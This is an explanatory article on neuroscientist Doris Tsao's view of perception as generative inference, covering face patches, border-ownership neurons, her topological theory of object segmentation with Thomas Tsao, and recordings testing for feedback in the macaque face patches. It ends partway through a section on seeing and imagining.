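# Doris Tsao on perception as generative inference and what deep networks lack

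## What does Doris Tsao think the brain does when it sees?

Doris Tsao is a neuroscientist who studies how the primate brain turns patterns of light into the sight of objects. She is known mainly for her work on faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher reported a small region of the human brain that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Tsao, then a graduate student, looked for a counterpart in macaque monkeys and, with Winrich Freiwald, mapped six such regions, called face patches. They recorded from single neurons and found that cells in the early patches respond to a face only from particular angles, while cells in later patches respond to the same person from any angle. Tsao's group later reconstructed the face a monkey was looking at from the activity of about 200 neurons. Kanwisher, Freiwald and Tsao shared the 2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience for these discoveries.

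Tsao is moving from the University of California, Berkeley to the Astera Institute, a research organisation that named her chief scientist of its new brain programme, Astera Neuro, in December 2025. She will stay in California, according to The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026), which corrected a newspaper story that said she would open a laboratory in Hangzhou.

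Tsao thinks the brain produces what a person consciously sees. Signals from the eyes determine what the brain produces and keep it consistent with the world, but the person is aware of what the brain produces, not of the signals themselves. She has also worked with her father, the mathematician Thomas Tsao, on a separate theory of how a visual system could pick out objects from the geometry of surfaces.

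### From the eye to the temporal lobe

Light strikes the photoreceptors of the retina, and the optic nerve carries the retina's output to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station that passes it to primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Cells in the retina and the relay respond to small spots of light. In V1, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells that responded to edges rather than spots, each at its own place in the visual field. V2, the next area, may help pick out the borders and textures of objects. Tsao called this account of the middle stages a cartoon in a 2024 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Doris Tsao on How the Brain Turns Vision Into the World*. She said the areas beyond V1 remain poorly understood because so many laboratories study V1.

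From V2 the signals travel on to inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects and where the face patches lie. This route, the ventral stream, is used for recognition. A second route, the dorsal stream, leads towards the brain's motor areas and processes where things are and their three-dimensional shape, so that a hand can grasp them. Brain injuries show that the two functions are separate, since some patients can pick up an object they cannot recognise, while others can recognise an object but not grasp it properly.

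Connections between visual areas usually run in both directions, although the word "stream" suggests one-way flow. About two-thirds of all possible pairs of visual areas are connected, usually with similar densities in each direction, according to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024), a paper by thirteen scientists, including Tsao. The retina is an exception because it receives no feedback from the relay.

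Why the brain has so many feedback connections is an open question. Feedback might carry learning signals that slowly tune the forward pathway, or it might direct attention, and in either case the forward pathway could still recognise objects by itself. Feedback might also carry expectations about the signals coming from the eyes. *Consistency of Border-Ownership Cells across Artificial Stimuli, Natural Stimuli*, by Hesse and Tsao, describes a problem that makes signalling in both directions an attractive idea. Recognising an object is easier once it has been separated from a cluttered scene, but separating it is easier if the brain already knows what it is.

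### Two ways to read an image

Let *o* stand for the image and *z* for the facts about the world that the brain needs from it, such as an object's identity, shape or distance. A discriminative model represents only p(*z* | *o*), the probability of the facts given the image. The standard example is a feedforward network that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, with signals passing once from input to output. A generative model represents how probable each combination of facts and image is. It usually does this with a prior, p(*z*), which is the probability of the facts before seeing the image, and a likelihood, p(*o* | *z*), which is the probability of the image given those facts. Bayes' rule combines the two to give p(*z* | *o*), which is proportional to p(*o* | *z*) × p(*z*).

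When *z* consists of shapes, surfaces and lighting, the likelihood describes how a scene produces an image, as computer graphics does. Seeing is then inverse graphics, which means inferring the scene that would produce a given image. There is rarely a formula for this inference. One method that doesn't need a formula is analysis by synthesis, in which the system proposes a scene, generates the image that scene would produce, compares it with the input and revises the proposal.

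A shaded disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and both explain the image equally well. If bumps and dents are equally common, and light comes from above 90% of the time whatever the shape, then a bump lit from above has a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a dent lit from below has one of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The other two combinations would put the bright side at the bottom, so they don't fit the image. The likelihoods of the two that fit are equal and cancel, so the preference for a bump comes entirely from knowledge about light. The posterior probability of a bump is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

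Shape and lighting also have to be consistent with each other. A system that guessed them separately, choosing "bump" 90% of the time and, independently, "light from above" 90% of the time, would produce an impossible pair, such as a dent lit from above, 18% of the time. A generative model avoids this because it evaluates whole scenes.

A discriminative network trained on enough labelled discs from the same world would also report a bump with 90% confidence, and it need not represent the light at all. The two would differ in a room lit from the floor, where the generative model needs only a new prior for the light, because the physics that links shape, light and shading has not changed. Peters and colleagues count this kind of transfer among the chief advantages of the generative approach. Its weakness is speed, since people can classify a picture within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves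 little time for rounds of guessing and checking.

The joint paper therefore treats the two approaches as the ends of a spectrum. At one end, vision is entirely discriminative. A little further along, seeing is still discriminative, but the brain uses generative machinery for mental imagery or to train the visual system. Hybrids in the middle use both approaches during seeing. A fast forward pass might supply a first guess, which generative feedback then refines if the image is dim, partly hidden or unfamiliar. Or the forward pass might reduce the image to a summary, so that the generative model has to explain only the summary, not every pixel. Some behavioural evidence supports this second kind of hybrid, which matched human performance better than a purely discriminative or purely generative model in a study of how people perceive objects draped in cloth. The thirteen authors, drawn about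 equally from both camps, concluded that either framework can plausibly accommodate many of the findings usually cited for one of them.

### The case for a generated percept

As Tsao described it to Carroll, her own position is towards the generative end. On this view, the brain itself produces everything that reaches consciousness. The forward sweep through V1, V2 and beyond works out what to generate, and a top-down process then recreates the world. Tsao calls this predictive coding or the generative model theory, though she uses "predictive coding" loosely. Strictly, the term refers to the theory that higher areas send predictions down and receive back only the errors.

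Tsao thinks that the brain has a generative model, that feedback does the generating, and that the output of this feedback is the content of experience. The first claim does not imply the other two, because a feedforward network can in principle carry out inference on a generative model without feedback or rendering. She offers this account as a mechanism and does not think that it, or any theory she has met, explains why there is experience at all.

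Tsao compares the brain to a video game engine. A game engine can draw endlessly many scenes, but only scenes its rules allow, and a few settings determine everything on the screen. In Tsao's view, the senses adjust the settings and the brain renders the result. Changing one setting can change many details at once, at every level of the visual system. If someone takes a patch of cloud for a face, the higher areas bias V2 towards the edges a face would have, and V2 in turn signals to V1 that one spot should be a little darker because it is the eye.

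Tsao's main argument uses the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces in profile. When a viewer sees the vase, both edges belong to it, and nobody sees one edge as the side of a vase and the other as the outline of a face. The ownership of the edges also matches the object the viewer sees, even though the neurons that register which side owns an edge are in V2 and those that register "vase" are in a different area. Yet the V2 neurons for the left and right edges don't communicate directly. If each edge were assigned independently, with even odds, the two would disagree half the time. Tsao argues that they match because the brain has settled on a vase and generated both edges from it.

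### Could the edges agree without a generative model?

An occluding contour, the edge where one surface hides another, belongs to the nearer surface. The V2 neurons in this argument, called border-ownership neurons, fire more when that surface lies on their preferred side. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* (2014) describes how one neuron's firing falls and another's rises when the figure moves to the other side. In *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes* (2016), about a quarter of the sampled neurons had firing that depended on ownership both in photographs of natural scenes and in drawings of squares, and 94% of those neurons favoured the same side in both.

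Simple competition can make the signals of such neurons consistent. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the ownership of the left and right edges, with +1 for the vase and −1 for a face, and let the wiring give each combination an energy *E* = −*J* *s*₁*s*₂, where *J* is positive. The energy is −*J* when the two values match and +*J* when they differ. A network that settles into low-energy states will therefore assign both edges to the vase or both to the faces, and if the winning neurons respond more weakly over time, the percept will flip from one to the other. The circuit contains no model of vases and predicts no image. It also doesn't need a direct link between the two edges, because neurons in between can pass the influence along.

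Peters and colleagues accept that something similar could arise in a discriminative network. A network with lateral connections, trained on ordinary recognition, might learn which edges tend to go together and use that to fill in a missing stretch of line. They add that one might call this "emergent local generative inference", which blurs the boundary between the two kinds of model.

Timing counts against a purely lateral explanation. In V1 and V2, neurons that cover distant parts of the scene sit far apart, and the fibres within each area conduct slowly. Von der Heydt (2015), in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, estimates that lateral signals would be delayed by about 100 milliseconds, yet border-ownership signals appear as early as 10 to 35 milliseconds after a neuron begins to respond. Von der Heydt instead proposes a loop through a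 higher area, over fibres ten times as fast. Cells there would group the edges around one region and feed back to the neurons that assign those edges to it.

That supports Tsao's hunch that the agreement comes from higher areas, though a grouping cell need not encode what a vase looks like. In natural scenes, border-ownership signals emerge well before object-selective activity reaches inferotemporal cortex, so recognition of the object there cannot be what first assigns its edges. The face-vase drawing may be different, because its two readings last long enough for slow lateral signals, or late feedback from recognition, to make the signals agree. The early timing of a response to an unambiguous square cannot show which of these happens.

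Anatomical evidence has not distinguished between the routes either. Franken and Reynolds (2021), in *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, found that ownership signals arise earliest in the deep layers of the cortex, and suggested that feedback and horizontal connections might both supply the context. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* (2026) notes that both kinds of input to V1 largely bypass its middle layer. Activity outside that layer therefore does not by itself identify the source.

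Even a network with no feedback can assign borders. In the network that Supèr and colleagues (2010) describe in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, an earlier layer separates figure from background. Each neuron in the next layer is excited by input from one side of an edge and inhibited by input from the other, and responds when the figure lies on the excitatory side. The network assigns both edges to the same figure because both assignments depend on the same earlier signal. But a fixed feedforward network always produces the same output for the same image, so it cannot explain why the vase turns into faces while the drawing stays still. Something inside the system has to change, and competition with fatigue would be enough.

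In *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) offer evidence for the role of prediction. They studied PredNet, an artificial network modelled on predictive coding and trained, without labels for foreground, to predict the next frame of video from car-mounted cameras. In its three upper layers, 20 to 40% of the error-signalling units they could test showed border ownership, against 5% expected by chance. Disabling these units harmed prediction more than disabling the same number of others. When they trained the same architecture on sequences of identical frames, so that it only had to reproduce a picture, no significant share of border-ownership units appeared. The need to predict a moving world is therefore a plausible reason for a visual system to develop these cells. The study doesn't establish that the brain's own cells arose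 that way, or that their output is what a person experiences.

Lateral wiring alone cannot easily explain the agreement between levels, because connections inside V2 do not reach the neurons that register "vase". Some vertical link has to exist, but it could be modest, with "vase" neurons and neurons that assign edges to the vase exciting each other and suppressing their rivals. Perception is also less consistent than Tsao's argument requires. When one object partly hides another, viewers tend to continue the hidden object's lines or complete its shape symmetrically, even where that contradicts what they know it looks like. Peters and colleagues suggest that the brain may hold some low-level conclusions fixed, whatever the higher levels imply. Tsao's favourite illusion also suggests that perception can be inconsistent. A face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque,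 but it looks normal when the whole picture is rotated by 180 degrees, although its parts still contradict the whole. Tsao thinks that the face areas fall silent because their wiring does not suit inverted faces, and that the viewer does not sense that anything is missing.

The face-vase argument strongly supports the claim that distant edges and separate levels influence one another, but gives weaker support to the claim that this influence is generative. Feedback in a competitive circuit only has to favor one of the readings that the image already allows, whereas feedback in Tsao's engine has to supply detail, down to the darker spot in V1 where the eye of a face seen in a cloud should be. Her laboratory had spent about five years looking for evidence of such feedback when she told Carroll that "the jury is still out."

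## How could a visual system find and follow objects without learning?

The face-vase argument concerns a brain that already knows what vases and faces are. Tsao's second theory is about an earlier step, in which a stream of changing images first becomes a set of separate, lasting objects. The theory began when Tsao, then an undergraduate, brought home a textbook on differential topology, the mathematics of smooth shapes and the smooth mappings between them. Her father studied it and, she told Carroll, realised that it applied to vision. In *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking*, Tsao and Tsao (2022) prove that moving views of a scene contain enough information to pick out its objects and follow them. They also describe a program that does this on artificial video without any training.

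Segmentation is the division of an image into the separate objects or surfaces it shows. It is hard because the colours of two points and the distance between them don't reliably show whether they belong to the same object. Tracking is the identification of the same object across views and over time. It is also hard because the front and back of a horse look nothing alike, and a horse that walks behind a fence appears as several pieces. Computer-vision researchers now usually train networks to do both, but Tsao and her father argue that, in principle, neither needs learning.

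### What the light contains

Light reflected from surfaces crosses every point in the air around them. The psychologist James J. Gibson called the pattern of light arriving at a point from all directions the optic array. A moving eye samples one array after another. Gibson argued that changes between arrays carry information about surfaces that no single image contains. He proposed to "assign part of this burden to light itself" instead of making the nervous system do all the work of perception.

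This put Gibson at odds with two older traditions. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that people judge distance by unconscious inference from past experience. Immanuel Kant held that the mind supplies the idea of space in advance. In the long supplement to a preprint with the same title as the published paper, Tsao and Tsao (2021) point out that both men thought the images in the eyes could not be enough, and they side with Gibson. To demonstrate, they made a pair of pictures, one for each eye, from a pattern of the Los Angeles skyline. A viewer who combines the pictures sees a bear that neither shows alone, because it exists only in the differences between them.

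The theory assumes that the world consists of separate objects with smooth, textured surfaces, under light that is constant within any small region. It also assumes that the observer views the world from a moving point, although two eyes can supply two viewpoints at once.

### Why moving views remove the ambiguity

Tsao and Tsao call inverse graphics "fully constrained" given a sequence of views in which the observer or the objects move. Most researchers regard the problem as underdetermined, because a point in an image fixes the direction of whatever sent the light but not its distance. Infinitely many scenes therefore fit any one picture, and a viewer needs experience or built-in preferences to choose among them. Tsao and Tsao attribute this ambiguity to starting with a single picture.

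Lines of sight to a point from two different places cross only at that point, so a viewer can find the point's distance by moving. If the viewer steps sideways by a distance *b*, a point at distance *Z* shifts in the image by *s* = *b*/*Z*, measured on an image plane one unit in front of the eye. Its distance is therefore *Z* = *b*/*s*. A viewer who moves can tell whether the shaded disc is a bump or a dent without assuming that light comes from above. If the disc's rim is 100 centimetres away and the viewer moves 1 centimetre, the rim shifts by 0.0100. The top of a bump 5 centimetres high shifts by 1/95, or about 0.0105, and the bottom of an equally deep dent shifts by 1/105, or about 0.0095.

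The views give relative distances but not absolute size, because the images would be identical if every distance in the scene and the viewer's step both doubled. If a surface changes shape between views, its shifts combine the effects of depth and the change of shape. The calculation also presupposes that the viewer knows which point in one view matches which point in the next. Tsao and Tsao accept this and split the problem in two. "Fully constrained" describes only the mathematics of how surfaces determine the relations between views, which is exact. Finding those relations in actual images is a detection problem, with noise and ambiguity.

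### From patches to whole objects

The method starts with a small patch of one surface, seen from two nearby points. The two images of the patch differ, but the first can be stretched and bent like a rubber sheet to match the second, without tears or gaps. Mathematicians call such a smooth, reversible mapping a diffeomorphism. Tsao and Tsao prove that a diffeomorphism always relates the two images if the patch is continuous and visible from both points. They also prove the converse, that a diffeomorphism between two images always specifies a surface if the lines of sight it pairs meet in space. A program can therefore test whether part of an image shows one continuous surface by looking for such a mapping.

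The mapping fails at an occluding contour. As a viewer moves past an apple in front of a wall, a strip of wall comes into view on one side of the apple and another strip disappears on the other. Neither strip has a counterpart in the other view, so no stretching can match the wall's side of the edge, while the apple's side still matches. This one-sided failure shows that the edge is an object's boundary and that it belongs to the side that still matches. The edge of a sticker on the apple is only a texture edge, because the same stretching fits both sides of it. People are sensitive to this cue. The psychologist Ken Nakayama and colleagues found that strips visible to only one eye are enough to make viewers see one surface in front of another, an effect they named da Vinci stereopsis.

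A rounded object complicates the test because moving also reveals a sliver of the object's own far side. This sliver is much narrower than the newly visible strip of background. If ε is the size of the viewer's step relative to the distances in the scene, the strip's width is proportional to ε and the sliver's width is proportional to ε². When ε is 0.01, ε² is 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller, though the actual ratio of the widths also depends on the particular distances and curvature.

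The square arises because the viewer sees the sliver almost edge-on. Suppose the line of sight grazes a ball of radius *R*, and the step moves the grazing point around the ball by an angle ε. The newly visible surface is *R*ε long, but its apparent width is *R*(1 − cos ε), or about *R*ε²/2. Halving the step doubles the ratio between the two strips, but also makes both narrower and harder to detect.

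The system must still connect views that have nothing in common, such as the front and back of the horse. Someone who walks round the horse sees its head and shoulder, then its shoulder and flank, then its flank and tail. The shoulder in the first view maps onto the shoulder in the second, and the flank in the second maps onto the flank in the third, so all these patches belong to one surface. Tsao and Tsao define an object as all the patches that such overlaps can link, as overlapping maps make up an atlas. Each patch has to match only its neighbours in the chain, and the system needs no prior knowledge of horses.

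However, the chain follows surfaces, and a continuous surface can span more than one object. The proofs assume that separate objects never touch, which Tsao and Tsao call a simplification. A cup on a table breaks this assumption. Where the front of the cup meets the table, no strip appears or disappears as the viewer moves, so the chain can run from the cup onto the table. The viewer could tell the two apart only if someone lifted the cup or if the viewer knew about cups.

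### Receptive fields that change shape

To apply the theory, a program must check whether some stretching turns one image patch into another. Over a small region, any smooth stretching is close to an affine transformation, which combines shifting, rotating, scaling and skewing and can be described by six numbers. The program searches for those six numbers with what Tsao and Tsao call dynamic receptive fields.

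A receptive field in this sense is a pattern of weights. The program multiplies each pixel by the weight at its position and adds up the results, which is also a common model of what a neuron in V1 does. It uses 18 fields, each a patch of soft-edged stripes with one of six orientations and one of three widths. Let γ be the list of 18 measurements that the fields take from the first image. Let *a* = (*a*₁₁, *a*₁₂, *a*₂₁, *a*₂₂, *t*ₓ, *t*ᵧ) be a candidate transformation, in which the first four numbers set the rotation, scaling and skew, and the last two set the horizontal and vertical shift. Then γ′(*a*) is the list of measurements that the fields take from the second image after the program has warped them to compensate for *a*. The program looks for the *a* that minimises

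*E* = ||γ′(*a*) − γ||²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the second image is the first one moved ten pixels to the right, fields that also move ten pixels to the right take the same measurements as before. *E* then falls to zero at *a* = (1, 0, 0, 1, 10, 0).

Warping the fields has a practical advantage over warping the image. To improve a guess, the program needs the rate at which *E* changes with each of the six numbers. It can calculate these rates because the fields have an exact formula, whereas an image is only a grid of brightness values. The program starts from 81 different shifts, improves each guess over ten rounds, and keeps the result with the lowest *E*.

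The program does this separately for the two sides of each edge it samples. If both sides give nearly the same six numbers, it classifies the edge as texture, and if they differ, as an occluding contour. To find which side owns the contour, it warps each side of the edge in the first frame by that side's transformation, compares the result with the next frame, and picks the side with the smaller discrepancy.

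The program then merges regions separated only by a texture edge, and carries each label forward to any region in the next frame that contains a matching patch. At the end, it goes back over the video using the complete network of links. If the links join two pieces at any time, it gives them the same label, even in frames where something in front of them makes them look separate.

### A test on artificial video

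The test video had 160 frames and four objects, a bear and three leaves, which changed shape drastically and passed in front of one another. Each object also had an internal texture edge to mislead the program. The program sampled 100 neighbourhoods along the edges in each frame and made 13 segmentation errors. A baseline that treated every edge as an object boundary would have made 640, or one per object per frame. Tracking corrected all 13 errors. In one frame, the program mistook the texture edge inside a leaf for an object boundary, but tracking still assigned the inner region to the right leaf because that region was linked to the previous frame.

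Tsao and Tsao attribute this robustness to redundancy. About five measurements were enough to segment a surface correctly, and an object whose outline runs through 100 neighbourhoods for 100 frames would supply 10,000. Redundancy works best when errors are independent. If they were, and each measurement were right 80% of the time, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time, and the majority of a hundred almost always. A reflection sliding along a surface could cause errors in many measurements at once, and taking more measurements would not correct them.

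The video was also an easy case. It had no noise, the surfaces were opaque, and the authors generated an edge map and a map of the enclosed regions along with each frame, so the program did not have to find the edges. They moved and deformed the objects with affine transformations, the same family the program fits. The program identified the background as the region whose pixels most often stayed the same between frames, which works only if the background stays still. The result shows that the steps work together when their assumptions hold, but the video did not include the case the theorems are about, a moving observer among curved surfaces.

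A tracking network from 2019 lost the objects very early in the same video. Tsao and Tsao suggest that it failed because the images were unlike its training data. That is plausible, but their own program had an advantage because it received the region maps for every frame.

Tsao told Carroll that "you don't need any training data" to work out that different views show the same thing. Both versions of the paper make a more limited claim, and say that learning will "almost certainly be essential" for real video. A system would need it to produce good region maps, handle thin objects such as chair legs, and combine local signals into a coherent account of the scene. The published version adds that surfaces whose brightness depends on the viewing angle would cause difficulties, which other, learned cues could help overcome.

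Learning is also needed when an object disappears completely. Carroll had described the paper as explaining how people know that an object is the same one after it passes behind an obstacle. The chain of overlaps does explain this if part of the object stays visible, or if its pieces join up at another time. If the whole object vanishes, the chain breaks, and the authors say the system then needs knowledge of how natural scenes behave to restore the link.

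Tsao and Tsao describe their theory as "a mathematical necessity". That fairly describes their theorems about light, given their assumptions, but whether brains use this information is a question for experiments. They cite border-ownership neurons as one sign that brains do, but say nobody knows what signal in the brain could link the patches of one object. Thomas Tsao has a commercial interest in the idea, which the preprint discloses. He co-founded and works for OpticArray Technologies, which applies it to machine vision, and is an inventor on a related US patent. The code for the test is public.

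### Does the viewer pick up the scene or generate it?

Tsao and Tsao write that the perception of surfaces and contours "does not require observer-dependent interpretations". The preprint extends this to surfaces that the viewer cannot see. When a book covers part of a table, people see that the table continues behind it. According to the preprint, they pick this up directly from the light, without inferring it from past experience. Yet Tsao told Carroll that the brain generates everything a person is conscious of, which is much closer to Helmholtz's view than to Gibson's, which the paper follows.

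The two positions can both be true, because the paper is about the information that reaches the eyes and the generative theory is about what produces experience. Light could specify a scene completely and the brain could still construct its own version of it. In Tsao's comparison with a game engine, the geometry of moving views would adjust the engine's settings. Astera's description of her current programme, in which conscious experience begins from a stable model of persistent objects, would fit this combination. But a generative model has less to add when the light specifies more. The ambiguity of images is one reason to think the brain needs such a model, and the paper argues that moving views remove much of that ambiguity.

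Tsao told Carroll that the theory had a lot to do with the hypothesis that the brain performs Bayesian inference. In her view, dynamic receptive fields, which adjust to counteract a change in the image, do the same thing as a top-down signal that predicts the sensory input. The program estimates a transformation, compares the measurements it gives with the ones it should give, and revises the estimate, as in analysis by synthesis. Its test for ownership also predicts part of the next frame.

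If the errors in the 18 measurements are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ², the likelihood of a transformation *a* is proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), so the transformation with the lowest *E* has the highest likelihood. But *E* contains no prior, the part of Bayesian inference that decided between the bump and the dent. Minimising *E* therefore finds the most probable transformation only if all transformations were equally probable beforehand.

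A larger difference is in what the system generates. The program predicts one view by warping another. It has no representation of a bear or a light source, and it could not produce an image of a scene without first receiving one. The paper also suggests that the brain does this work locally, in areas laid out like a map of the visual field, and the matching needs no signal from a higher area that identifies the object. Tsao's link therefore makes it plausible that the brain uses prediction and correction to match views, but it does not support her further claim about conscious experience.

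The face-vase drawing, which Tsao and Tsao use to illustrate border ownership, shows a limit of their geometric theory. In the theory, an occluding contour has exactly one owner, and a moving viewer can identify the owner from the strip of background that appears on the other side. But moving in front of the drawing uncovers nothing behind the vase or the faces, because the drawing is flat. The light specifies a sheet of paper with ink on it, so the viewer's brain has to supply the vase and the faces.

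## Do recordings from the brain show that perception is generated?

Tsao's search for generative feedback was still inconclusive when she spoke to Carroll in 2024. The face patches suit this search because they are strongly connected to one another in both directions. Her group records from them with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with thousands of contacts that pick up hundreds of single neurons at once. This lets the group compare the timing of signals in two patches while a monkey looks at a picture.

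Tsao had set out the plan a year earlier in an abstract for Peters and Kriegeskorte's symposium *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations* (2023). She wrote that experimental evidence for a generative model in the visual system "remains lacking". Her experiments used ambiguous images, noisy or degraded images, and images that arise inside the brain during electrical stimulation, drug-induced hallucinations or dreams. These internal images would give the most direct test, because they don't correspond to anything in the light reaching the eyes. The abstract includes no results, but her student Yuelin Shi has since reported some for degraded and ambiguous faces.

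### Which patch recognises a degraded face first?

Signals from the eyes reach ML, a face patch in the middle of the temporal lobe, before they reach AM, the patch nearest the front. When a face is clear, ML should represent the person's identity before AM does on either account. The predictions differ when noise or an obstacle hides part of the face. If ML depends on feedback from AM, then AM should represent the identity first and send back a prediction that fills in the missing parts. If signals only need to travel forward, ML should still represent the identity first, however poor the image.

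In *The Brain's Second Look*, a Caltech thesis that Tsao supervised, Shi (2026) recorded from both patches simultaneously while macaques passively viewed faces degraded in many ways. Shi measured when each patch's response to a degraded face came to match its representation of the intact face. This happened in ML before AM, as the feedforward account predicts. Shi concluded that degradation alone revealed no sign of top-down inference within inferotemporal cortex.

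This counts against the simplest version of Tsao's theory, but more flexible versions remain possible. The monkeys only had to look, so their brains may have had no reason to work out who was in a degraded picture. Feedback could also reach ML from areas outside the temporal lobe. Or the forward sweep could supply a first guess that AM refines later, in which case activity in ML would still resemble the response to an intact face before activity in AM did. But these versions are harder to distinguish from a mainly feedforward system that occasionally uses feedback.

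Slower recognition of blurred faces does not settle the question either. The Vision Sciences Society's *Face and Body Perception* describes recordings from ML and another face patch, AL. Information about the amount of blur emerged quickly, while information about identity came later, with a longer delay for blurrier faces. A system that guesses and checks would need more rounds for a blurrier image. A feedforward system might also take longer, because its neurons would need more time to add up weak signals before they could distinguish one face from another.

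Shi found a more promising result with Mooney faces, which are photographs reduced to areas of pure black and white. Many look like blotches until the viewer has seen the original, after which the face is easy to see. Once monkeys had learned to associate Mooney faces with their originals, ML's responses to different upright Mooney faces became easier to tell apart and corresponded better to its responses to the originals. Shi suggests that the brain uses top-down signals only when it has learned something that can resolve the ambiguity.

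The result shows that experience affects a fairly early stage of face processing, but not how. Learning could have strengthened feedback to ML, or it could have changed the forward connections so that the next forward sweep handled Mooney faces better by itself. The timing of the change within each response would help distinguish these possibilities, since feedback should take effect late. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (Liang She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports a late effect of memory, in which familiarity with faces changed the neurons' tuning at long latency.

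Ralf Haefner, who spoke at the same symposium as Tsao, presented evidence that the brain sends expectations down to sensory areas. In his experiments, people had to weigh a series of visual clues. They gave early clues too much weight and were overconfident, as would happen if a provisional decision changed how their sensory areas responded to later clues. Haefner estimated that this feedback takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

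Haefner also reported a sign of it in neurons. If feedback pushes all the neurons that favour one answer in the same direction, they share an error that averaging over more neurons cannot remove. He found correlations of this kind and argued that attention or learning would not easily explain his results. These results are good evidence that feedback carries expectations in simple laboratory tasks. But an expectation can bias a choice between two answers without generating the detail of a scene.

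### Can one forward pass recover the scene?

Feedforward vision can do more than attach labels. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues built a network that learns to invert a graphics program for three-dimensional faces. It does this in a single forward pass, without the slow rounds of guessing and checking in analysis by synthesis.

The network accounted for human judgements and for several stages of processing in the monkey face patches better than leading computer-vision models did. It also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face that bulges towards the viewer. The illusion is a natural example for the generative theory, because the viewer's knowledge that faces bulge outwards seems to override the image. But training can build that knowledge into a network's forward connections, so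 that the network needs no feedback when it processes an image of the mask.

If the brain works this way, Tsao is right that vision recovers the causes of an image but wrong that feedback has to recreate the image as we see it. The match between the network and the face patches supports inverse graphics but not her account of conscious experience.

The match also doesn't rule out other feedforward models, since very different networks can represent faces in similar ways. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* that theoretically distinct models often make indistinguishable predictions. They found support both for networks that learn to invert a generative model and for networks that learn to discriminate between natural images of faces.

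### A code that changes in 20 milliseconds

A fixed feedforward network is harder to reconcile with a discovery that Tsao's group made while studying an older dispute about face cells. Some researchers think these cells use a special code for faces, while others think they describe every object with the same general code and merely respond most to objects with face-like features. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face cells use the general code first and then switch to a special one.

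They showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, while recording from ML or AM. To describe the pictures, they used AlexNet, an artificial network for classifying images, and reduced its description of each picture to 60 numbers. They modelled a neuron's response as

*r* = **c** · **f**,

where **f** is the list of numbers for the picture and **c** is the list of weights the neuron gives them. The weights define a direction in the 60-dimensional space, called the neuron's preferred axis. Pictures further along this axis make the neuron fire more.

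Averaged over the whole response, a face cell's axis for faces was unrelated to its axis for other objects, whereas the two would be the same if face cells used one general code. The researchers found the reason by fitting the axes in successive windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes pointed in similar directions, towards the region of the space that contains faces. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions that separate faces from other objects, while the axis for other objects stayed the same. The neurons also became sensitive to finer differences between faces. The population made this change in less than 20 milliseconds, and about 62% of the analysed cells in ML and 57% of those in AM clearly reversed.

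A simplified neuron with two weights shows what the switch could achieve. Its inputs are how face-like a picture is and the distance between the eyes, and its output is its firing relative to its average. Two faces have the values (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.8). With early weights of (1, 0), the neuron responds to both with 1, so it detects a face but its response doesn't distinguish them. With late weights of (−0.5, 1), it responds with −0.3 to the first and 0.3 to the second. Similarly, when the researchers recorded from enough real neurons, they could reconstruct individual faces better from late activity than from early activity. A decoder fitted to the early code failed completely on the late one.

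Strong firing alone did not cause the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces excited the cells more than some faces did but did not trigger it, and some degraded faces triggered it even though the cells responded weakly to them.

The switch is strong evidence that the response to even a clear, isolated face changes over time in a way that one set of fixed weights cannot describe. It is weaker evidence for generation. Shi and colleagues suggest that the reversal in effect subtracts what all faces have in common. Predictive coding would imply something similar, because a brain that has detected a face could predict an average one and keep only the differences. But neurons in ML could perform the same subtraction by inhibiting one another, without predicting an image.

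The timing favours this local explanation. AM switched later than ML, so AM's switch cannot have caused ML's, although AM's response before its own switch might still have helped to trigger ML's. Shi and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, in which each unit's activity feeds into the next time step, and found that a simple form of mutual inhibition can reverse a pattern of responses. Because they trained the network to produce the reversal, the result shows that such a circuit can produce it, but not that the brain uses one. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Tsao said that her group's initial findings point to local circuits but that the group lacks "clinching evidence".

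In the same article, the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort suggested that the switch might reflect a change in conscious experience, not just a move from detecting a face to identifying it. Face patches affect what an animal sees, since stimulating them electrically distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects. Tsao predicts that the switch will occur whenever someone sees a face in burnt toast. In the Nature recordings, pictures of face-like objects produced a weaker switch than real faces did, but the monkeys were not reporting what they saw. If the prediction holds, it would link the switch to seeing a face but would not show that feedback produced the experience.

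### Seeing and imagining

People can picture an object that is not in front of them, so the brain must be able to produce visual activity from within. Researchers can ask a person, but not a monkey, to do this. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, Wadia and colleagues (2026) recorded from patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Varun Wadia was Tsao's doctoral student, and Tsao and Ueli Rutishauser were senior authors of the study, published in *Science* in April 2026.

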